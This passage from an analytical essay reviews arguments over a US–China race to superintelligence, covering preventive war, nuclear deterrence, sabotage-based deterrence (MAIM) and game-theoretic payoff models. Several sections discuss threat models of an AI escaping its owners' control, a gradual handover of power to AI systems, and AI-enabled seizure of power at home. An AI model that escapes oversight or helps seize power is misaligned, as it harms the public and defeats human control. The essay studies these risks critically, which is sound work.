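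Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing either, and the main reason to race would disappear. The country might hide the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide (a later section returns to secrecy). Or its rivals might hold back from attacking because they think they can still win the race. That requires a close race, in which any country that slowed down for safety would risk losing.

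A country with a reason to attack may still decide not to. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection of essays published by RAND, an American research institute. In one essay, Karl Mueller points out that a war over AI would also require deterrence to fail. A country can discourage an attack by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals that they have little to fear. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first and then copy them. That may be a sensible strategy, but advocates of racing cannot count on it if they believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, since that would make second place worthless.

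In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that leaders would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They still think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself faster and faster.

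The doubt about science fiction doesn't help the advocate, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence have no reason to race for it. The other two doubts help more, because someone can believe in a decisive advantage and still think China would be too frightened to attack or unable to do enough damage. Katzke and Futerman have therefore shown that racing creates a motive for war, but not that war is likely. Even so, an advocate who says that a Chinese victory would be intolerable to the United States ought to explain why China would tolerate an American one.

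### A system stronger than any army

Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence is a much greater risk if the advocates are right about its military power, but they take no position on how likely it is overall. An AI that can defeat every army can defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be at least as bad as losing the race. They also think loss of control would be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress. Methods that control one system may fail on a successor many times more capable, and fast progress leaves little time to develop new ones.

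A short lead gives a large advantage only when progress is fast. If a rival is *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's system is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the rival's. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. These numbers are only illustrative, because there is no agreed unit for capability.

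A long lead could give a country the same advantage as fast progress. If capability doubles every year, a country six years ahead also has a system 64 times as capable as its rival's. Katzke and Futerman admit that a leader might pull away gradually, but they consider it less likely because rivals would see the lead growing and could attack or steal the technology long before the lead mattered. They also argue that gradual gains tend to spread across borders, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

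Neither reason is conclusive. The first assumes that rivals would be willing and able to interfere, which is in doubt. If they are afraid to attack and unable to steal enough to keep up, a leader making slow progress can extend its lead even though they can see it happening. The second is weaker if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and denies its rivals chips, as Amodei recommends. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and says AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let an early lead become decisive. Fast progress is probably the most likely route to a decisive advantage, but an advocate can expect a slow route without contradiction. Slow progress would allow more time to work on control, but it would also give China more time to prepare an attack.

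The argument about war is also harder to make if progress is very fast, because China may not notice a leap that takes only a few weeks in time to do anything. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the data centres have to be built first and are easy to see, so a worried rival could attack during construction. But the rival would then risk a nuclear war on a guess about what the data centres would produce.

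Aschenbrenner answers the worry about control in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He recommends a "healthy lead" because the leader can "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. A country two years ahead could spend one year on alignment and still win. This is a sensible plan for the leader, but it increases the first danger, a Chinese attack, because a large and obvious lead would persuade China that it cannot win by competing. A narrow lead would give China more hope and less reason to attack, but it would leave no time for the safety work. Advocates need a lead that allows time for safety work without alarming China, and it is not clear that one exists.

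Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report another reply, that faster AI development also speeds up alignment research. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and AI systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. This supports building more capable systems, but it's a poor reason to race a rival, because under that pressure the researchers and chips needed for alignment research could go to making the next system stronger. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in his essay for RAND that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

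### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman answer Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want democracies to win, by arguing that winning would endanger the winner's own democracy. Only a few people would control the system, perhaps the leaders of one company or part of the national security establishment. A system that gave them a decisive advantage over foreign armies would also give them one over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few. A race makes this worse, because they would have to build the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

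A RAND exercise gives some support to the point about haste. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise doesn't show whether real officials would do so, but it suggests that the belief in a first-mover advantage, which motivates the race, also makes people impatient with checks on power.

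The argument has a gap, though. The advocates' premise is that a state would gain the advantage, but Katzke and Futerman apply it to a few people inside the state. Nuclear weapons can destroy any army, but they are of little use to a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. The president still needs soldiers, police and officials to go along, and they can refuse. Superintelligence is more dangerous because it could do their work. A constitution could still divide control of the system among several institutions before anyone switched it on. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such limits would hold and think a race would leave no time to design them. Those doubts are reasonable, but they do not follow from the racing argument.

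This objection also applies only to people who want to race to protect democracy. An advocate who only wants American supremacy can accept the objection and still favor racing. Even someone who wants to protect democracy might accept some risk of dictatorship at home to prevent what looks like certain domination from abroad. Answering that person requires an estimate of both risks, which Katzke and Futerman do not give.

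### If nuclear weapons still deter

In another essay in the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise that the advocates and their critics share. He argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. In a made-up example, an attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 targets would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying them all.

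The attempts might not be independent, because an AI that took over a country's command system could disable all its weapons at once. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now, and that disabling communications would work only for a while. The defender also has many other options, such as building decoys or smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use. Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy can hunt them. To show how little a defender needs, Fearon cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States but is still quite secure against invasion.

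If Fearon is right, China has much less reason to attack an American project, because it could still deter the United States after the project succeeded. An advocate could use this to argue that racing is safe, but the same argument gives the United States much less reason to race, because it could still deter China if China got superintelligence first.

An advocate who concedes that superintelligence would not give a decisive military advantage loses most of the reason to race, while some of the danger remains. A system that cannot disarm a nuclear power might still escape its owners and do great harm. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

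Some military reasons to compete would also remain. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its adversaries without overturning that balance. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would be an example of subnuclear dominance. Fearon concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. These are good reasons not to fall far behind, but they do not show that coming second would be fatal, as the racing argument requires.

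Leaders may disagree with Fearon. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what they believe, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Advocates who spread that expectation can help start a war even if they are wrong.

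Rendall and colleagues also question how anyone could know that Fearon is right. They compare people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them. The comparison is fair, but if we can't predict what a superintelligence could do, the advocates can't be confident that it would provide a decisive advantage. Fearon also argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. This is an internal critique, and it reaches Katzke and Futerman's third danger with a shorter argument.

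### Going faster, or just staying ahead

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, argues in the same collection that faster development could make war less likely. In her view the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. A quicker transition would leave less time for mistakes. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and learn how the other side would probably interpret their moves.

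Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a state that opens up may lose out to one that does not. More importantly, she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. If it were such a weapon, China could work out from a clear view of American progress how long it had left to attack. Someone who wants to win a race for military dominance therefore cannot use Kreps's defence of fast progress.

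Many American politicians want to preserve a general technological lead over China, which is a lesser goal than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that this was still the dominant view in US politics, and they don't argue against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that pursuing such a lead isn't a race in their sense, because a race has a finishing line and competition over economies or chips does not. A country that is behind can catch up later, so falling behind is much less frightening.

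Advocates can fall back on seeking a general lead in AI, but they then lose their argument for urgency. If the race has no finishing line, spending a few months on safety tests cannot lose the war. This position may also reassure China less than they hope. A country would need the same chips and data centres to build superintelligence, and a suspicious rival may not believe that they are for anything else.

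### When the advantage is only likely

An advocate might put the chance of a decisive advantage at 30 percent and still want to race, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

The risk of war depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to bring a decisive advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that China counts domination by the United States as a loss of 100, and that the American project has an 80 percent chance of success if nobody interferes. If success is certain to bring a decisive advantage, China's expected loss from waiting is 80. If it has only a 30 percent chance of doing so, the expected loss is 24. Now suppose that a missile attack on the data centres would reliably stop the project but bring China a loss of 40, counting the risk of nuclear war, and that a covert cyberattack would work equally well with a loss of only 10. China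 would then have reason to launch the missiles only in the first case, but reason to launch the cyberattack in both.

Uncertainty weakens the arguments based on the other two dangers much less. The worst harm comes from losing control of a system that no army can stop, or from a few people using one against their own country. The lower estimate makes both less likely, but it makes the military advantage less likely by the same proportion. If owning such a system wasn't worth the danger when the estimate was 100 percent, it isn't worth it at 30 percent. AI's ordinary harms and benefits now matter relatively more, but a country can get most of the benefits, such as economic growth, without racing.

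All this assumes that China and the advocate make the same estimate. But a Chinese official who reads Aschenbrenner will find a prediction of complete dominance, not a 30 percent chance of it. An advocate who privately thinks the advantage is only possible, but publicly argues as if it were certain, may provoke China to attack based on the higher estimate, when the expected benefit of racing is only what the lower estimate implies.

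### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that superintelligence might give one state complete control over its rivals, and they base a proposal for deterrence on the rivals' fear of this. If a state bids for such a monopoly, its rivals' survival is in danger whether the state succeeds or loses control of its AI. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by secretly corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

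This is an internal critique of the race for dominance, built on the same motive that Katzke and Futerman describe. Katzke and Futerman want a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, which the next section discusses along with the payoffs behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead rely on the threat, and want states to make it safer by agreeing in advance on how a dispute would escalate, allowing some view into data centres and building them far from cities. They also want the United States to keep competing in chips, weapons and economic strength.

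The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if the sabotage would work. A state that thinks it can hide its project, or protect it well enough, may go ahead anyway. And if progress is as fast as Katzke and Futerman expect, the saboteur has to pick the right moment with very little warning. It could attack what may be an ordinary commercial project, or wait too long and lose everything. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling, but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

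Frelinger and Mueller's main recommendation is also resilience. They would make the American AI industry better able to survive attacks, whatever course the technology takes. This conflicts with MAIM, which relies on every project being open to sabotage to keep the peace. If superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, protecting the data centres could frighten China into acting sooner or more violently. If it would not, protection makes an attack less tempting and does little to reduce stability. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends on whether the advantage is real, which Fearon disputes.

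### Critics who bring their own premises

Some other arguments against racing look like internal critiques but rely on a claim the advocates have not made. One popular version calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because people are much closer to building it than to controlling it. If that is true, it is a stronger objection than anything in Katzke and Futerman. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei do not accept it. They agree that people could lose control of such systems but expect to avoid it, so the critic first has to show that they are wrong about the engineering.

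Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use both methods. They first grant four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner the power to dominate others, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing for it or is likely to. They then list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Three are close to Katzke and Futerman's dangers. The other two are a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. An advocate of racing could accept the four assumptions and still deny these last two dangers, because neither follows from the assumptions. Later they challenge the assumptions themselves, questioning whether the winner could dominate the losers and whether anyone else is racing.

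Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing to build superintelligence. They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is right, the racing argument fails because there is no opponent, and answering it doesn't require an internal critique. But China could still start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so, in which case Aschenbrenner's warning would have helped to create the rival it described.

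## When does the danger make restraint the better choice?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence because a race to build it would be dangerous. But racing may still be each country's best choice even if the race harms everyone, so whether an agreement could hold depends largely on what a country would gain by racing after its rival had stopped.

### Two games and a misplaced pair of numbers

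A prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China might have these payoffs, with the American number first in each cell:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China has the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. Signing a treaty doesn't change this, because each country would still gain by breaking it.

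In a trust dilemma, racing against a restrained rival no longer pays:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does best by matching whatever China does. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust dilemma mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, which both countries prefer to mutual racing.

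The numbers in the second table come from Katzke and Futerman, but their printed table swaps the two cells where one country cooperates and the other defects. It gives "2,0" where the row player cooperates and the column player defects. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, a country facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation would then be best whatever the other country did, and neither country would need to trust the other. Their text describes a trust dilemma correctly, so the error is only in the table and does not affect the argument.

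That companies and governments are racing to build AI does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that the payoffs determine which game people are in, even if they all act as though they were playing another. Grace pictures cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do. A city cannot learn from its neighbours' hurry whether its own horse holds treasure or soldiers.

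### Accepting a 10 percent risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems to count against their argument. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

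The example is still compatible with a trust dilemma, because the decision depends on how much the United States suspects China. The United States would hold back if it were more than 90 percent sure that China had no such project. That threshold fits badly with Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be "far from perfect". Their payoff table supports the claim much better. If *q* is the chance that China restrains itself, restraint gives the United States 10*q* and racing gives it 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better once *q* exceeds one in nine. But the table's numbers are only illustrative, and the example shows how much the result depends on them.

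Katzke and Futerman could answer that the 10 percent covers only loss of control. If the risks of war and of a coup at home brought the total to 25 percent, the United States should hold back even with its suspicion at 20 percent.

The example also includes no reward for winning, following Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states put survival first. A state that wants only protection gains little by building superintelligence once its rival has stopped, so even a modest danger should deter it. This is a good objection, on their own terms, to people who want to race purely for defence. It is weaker against those who, like Amodei, also hope for lasting military superiority, because they see a reward in being the only side to build superintelligence.

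### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, includes the value of winning in its calculation. Winning the race with an aligned AI is worth *W*, losing to a rival's aligned AI is worth −*W*, and a disaster is worth −*D* to everyone. If neither side builds, both get 0. Whoever builds first has a chance *p* of losing control, and if both race, each is equally likely to be first.

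A country that builds alone wins with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise causes a disaster, so it can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves −*pD*. A country that restrains itself while the other builds can expect −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, the payoffs are:

| | 5 percent chance of disaster | 20 percent chance of disaster |
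|---|---|---|
| **Building alone** | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Mutual restraint** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mutual racing** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **Restraining alone** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Racing is the better reply to a racer in both columns. At 5 percent it is also the better reply to restraint, since 0.5 is more than 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma. The change comes where building alone is worth exactly nothing:

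(1 − *p*)*W* = *pD*, so *p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

With these numbers, the threshold is 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

The post is a reply to Aschenbrenner, who thinks the temptation to break a treaty would be too strong, and to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, which leaves the loser no chance to retaliate. Deterrence would therefore fail, in Ash's view, unless the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%". By the formula, a threshold of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks disaster would be no worse than winning would be good. If the chance of disaster is above the threshold, a country isn't tempted to break a treaty that its rival is keeping, so it doesn't need the threat of retaliation to hold it back.

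The post uses this argument against the people building AI. It reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, which is enough for a trust dilemma if disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the critic supplied that ratio. A reader replied that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, and that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might see winning as a matter of life and death. For someone who values winning that highly, the threshold is a 50 percent chance of disaster, and they can keep racing below it without contradiction. The critic's ratio is easier to defend when applied to a government that says it is racing only to avoid defeat.

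The post also assumes that a country building alone runs the same risk as two countries racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition makes losing control more likely, and if they are right, a country whose rival had stopped could take its time. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in a race but 5 percent for a lone builder. The situation is then what game theorists call "chicken", after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It differs from a trust dilemma because building alone, worth 0.5, is better than mutual restraint. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a country facing a determined builder does better by standing aside (−1.4) than by racing (−1.8). The case for both countries abstaining weakens as more of the danger comes from haste, since one careful builder would be fairly safe.

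### When one country is ahead

Real rivals are seldom equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard using four variables:

- The *capability gap* is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
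- *Technological uncertainty* determines how strongly a lead or a sprint affects who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that each country either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15 percent risk. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Earlier surveys put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent, while typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent. The 15 percent estimate is a reasonable rough guide to the danger of advanced AI in general, but it doesn't show that a pause would remove all of that danger.

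The variables produce four "strategic worlds". In *Preemption*, both countries race. In *Trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to. In *Safe Harmony*, the danger is so great that both pause. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries. Suppose two countries are equal, the winner takes the whole prize, and uncertainty is 0.1, a value the paper uses. A country that races against a pausing rival then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in Trust, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If one country instead has a lead that would give it an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, they are in Subversion when the harm is between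 about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The frontrunner will probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger, but the laggard has little chance unless it races.

Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the two boundaries for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Speed now achieves less, since racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning only to 68 percent. Roussel and colleagues interpret the higher uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two countries always wins.

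In this model, a "pause" therefore means slow, perfectly safe development that still ends with somebody gaining supremacy. A country that expects to lose the slow contest has a reason to reject a pause that would not apply to a lasting ban.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". On the settings above, equal countries would already be pausing if they considered losing control nine times as bad as winning is good, so Roussel and colleagues are in effect judging that governments fear losing control much less than that. They think the fear is growing, and cite warnings from experts, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risks and the new government institutes for AI safety. These show that concern has spread, but they are weak evidence about how a president would weigh a possible catastrophe against a Chinese victory.

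### RAND's models

The best-known model on the other side comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND that, despite its title, does not conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI, and one of them is certain to build it. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than one half.

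Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which it has to compare with *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so that the gain is 2. The game then depends on whether the danger costs more or less than that:

| | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerating alone** | 7 | 5 |
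| **Both careful** | 6 | 6 |
| **Both accelerating** | 5 | 3 |
| **Careful alone** | 3 | 1 |

The left column is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues at RAND call the right column a coordination game, and it has the structure of a trust dilemma. Their analysis and the blog post share the same logic, so anyone who insists that the race is one game or the other is making a claim about how the danger compares with the prize. But restraint in the post means not building superintelligence, while for Abraham and colleagues it means building AGI more carefully.

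Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them succeeds. Each country can then punish the other for accelerating by accelerating in every later round. Careful development may also bring better returns in the meantime. But the threat of punishment deters little if AGI could arrive in the next round, because its arrival ends the game. In their simpler version, where each country sticks to one policy, the returns have to outweigh the temptation to accelerate. With the numbers in the left column, careful development has to return at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50 percent. So when the prize exceeds the danger, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer.

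In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), another RAND researcher, is more pessimistic about repeated choices. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. This result supports the general point that restraint can become rational only when the danger is part of the calculation.

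### Why two countries that want to stop may still race

In a trust dilemma, a country should restrain itself only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the blog post's model, the chance that the rival restrains itself must exceed (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, that minimum is 81 percent when the chance of disaster, *p*, is 12 percent, 44 percent when *p* is 20 percent, and 11 percent when *p* is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore possible but very fragile when the danger is just over the threshold.

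The post is right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country deciding whether to build alone compares the chances of winning and disaster with mutual restraint. But Aschenbrenner and Ash are right that losing matters, because the worse it would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival to hold back too. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at a 20 percent risk of disaster rises from 44 to 71 percent.

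Once a country is sure that its rival will race, the size of the disaster no longer affects its choice between leading and following. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this situation. If AGI goes wrong, the country that deploys it first and the country that waits suffer equally, so the harm cancels out when they compare the two options. With the numbers used above, a 20 percent risk and no development costs, deploying first is worth −1.0. Waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −1.8, because in Tan's model the follower gets nothing if the AI is safe and bears the full disaster if it is not. Each country would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

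This does not refute Katzke and Futerman, because Tan leaves out the outcome they recommend, in which nobody builds. Tan acknowledges this, explaining that the model begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The model therefore describes the position of a government already in the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma. A government that believes it is in that position will not stop just because it is told that the danger is even greater than it thought; it needs a reason to believe that its rival will stop too.

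Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage or by sharing the prize. If whoever came second received half the prize, coming first would bring no advantage. A court could enforce such rules among companies in one country. But the racing argument assumes that the state that wins gains a decisive military advantage, and nobody could make such a state pay damages or keep a promise to share.

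The models also assume that both sides see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues state this explicitly, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a disaster as an objective fact. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, which is a reason to expect disagreement. One government that is confident in its own project's safety is enough to start a race. If American officials put the risk of their own project at 5 percent, building alone is worth 0.5 to them, and they will build even if they are sure that China will hold back. China then has to race as well, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

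Fear of disaster can become a reason to hurry. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's will want to be first for the sake of safety, and Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm a disaster would do multiplied by the difference between the risks the government assigns to the two projects. If the harm is 9 and the government thinks its own project is ten percentage points safer, the premium is 0.9, nearly as much as winning is worth. Both governments can reason this way, although at most one of them can have the safer project.

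Trust is harder to sustain with more players. Suppose a country has eight rivals, each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, and a single racer would spoil the agreement. The chance that all eight hold back is only 43 percent, just short of what the country needs to justify restraint at a 20 percent risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. A two-player model is more plausible for governments, because few countries have the chips and data centres to compete, but it assumes that each government can control its own companies.

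In a trust dilemma, racing is rational for a country that expects its rival to race, so each side has to know what the other expects as well as that it is rational. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that two states might trust each other simply by showing that they are rational, since neither would have a reason to cheat. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries need common knowledge of the danger and a way to verify what the other is doing.

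Inspections can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. An inspector has to see enough to detect cheating but not so much that the inspected country becomes less secure. This is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy, and both are true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to check, because its data centres would be hard to hide. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

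## Would aligned AI make it unimportant who builds it first?

Models of the AI race usually treat a rival's success as much worse than one's own, even when the rival's AI is perfectly safe. Some writers think this is a mistake because they expect an aligned superintelligence to create so much wealth that everyone would have plenty, including the people of the country that came second. If they are right, coming second is not much worse than coming first, and it makes no sense to accept extra danger to win. This is an argument against hurrying, not against building superintelligence at all, since somebody has to build it before there is any wealth to share.

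### Too much to fight over

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that there is no race to win if AI is an ordinary technology, and that anyone who thinks there is a race should worry about alignment. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power stayed the same, and today every developed country has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks most AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country that falls behind just has a slightly worse version. The exception would be an AI that improves itself so fast that one country suddenly has starships. But nobody would have time to correct such an AI between one improvement and the next, so Alexander expects it to escape control.

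Alexander then supposes that the AI stays aligned anyway, and asks why Xi Jinping would still put people in camps. He argues that Xi imprisoned the Uighurs because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He also expects "too much surplus" for disputes over dividing it to matter, whoever is in charge. The ruler only has to be decent enough not to enjoy hurting people. Alexander admits that this condition is "doing a lot of work", but thinks that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet it.

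The engineer Eric Drexler gives a more mathematical version in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He imagines two parties dividing the world's resources before and after a thousandfold expansion, and measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same. Taking 90 percent of the total instead of half is then worth ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, however large the total is. So the formula alone does not show that expansion makes greed less tempting. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote and appeals instead to psychology, saying that most people would be much keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

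Drexler also points out that a greedy party risks a conflict, so the argument works even without the psychology. Suppose each side now has half, and a side that tries to take 90 percent and fails is left with only what it has today.

| Total resources | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90 percent | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | any |
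| 1.5 times as large | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41 percent |
| 1,000 times as large | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92 percent |

After a thousandfold expansion, an 8 percent risk of failure is enough to make the attempt a bad bet, and a smaller risk would be enough if failure meant nuclear war.

A country with a decisive military advantage would face little of that risk, though, because nobody could stop it from taking 90 percent, or everything. Drexler's reasoning therefore applies much better to two countries that can still hurt each other than to the victor whom advocates of racing fear. Drexler responds that one party's resources need not threaten another's security, but he doesn't make the full case for this, and anyone who expects superintelligence to win wars has already rejected it. The calculation is more useful before the race is over, when both sides could still lose and so have good reason to agree on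 how to share.

### One order, two machines

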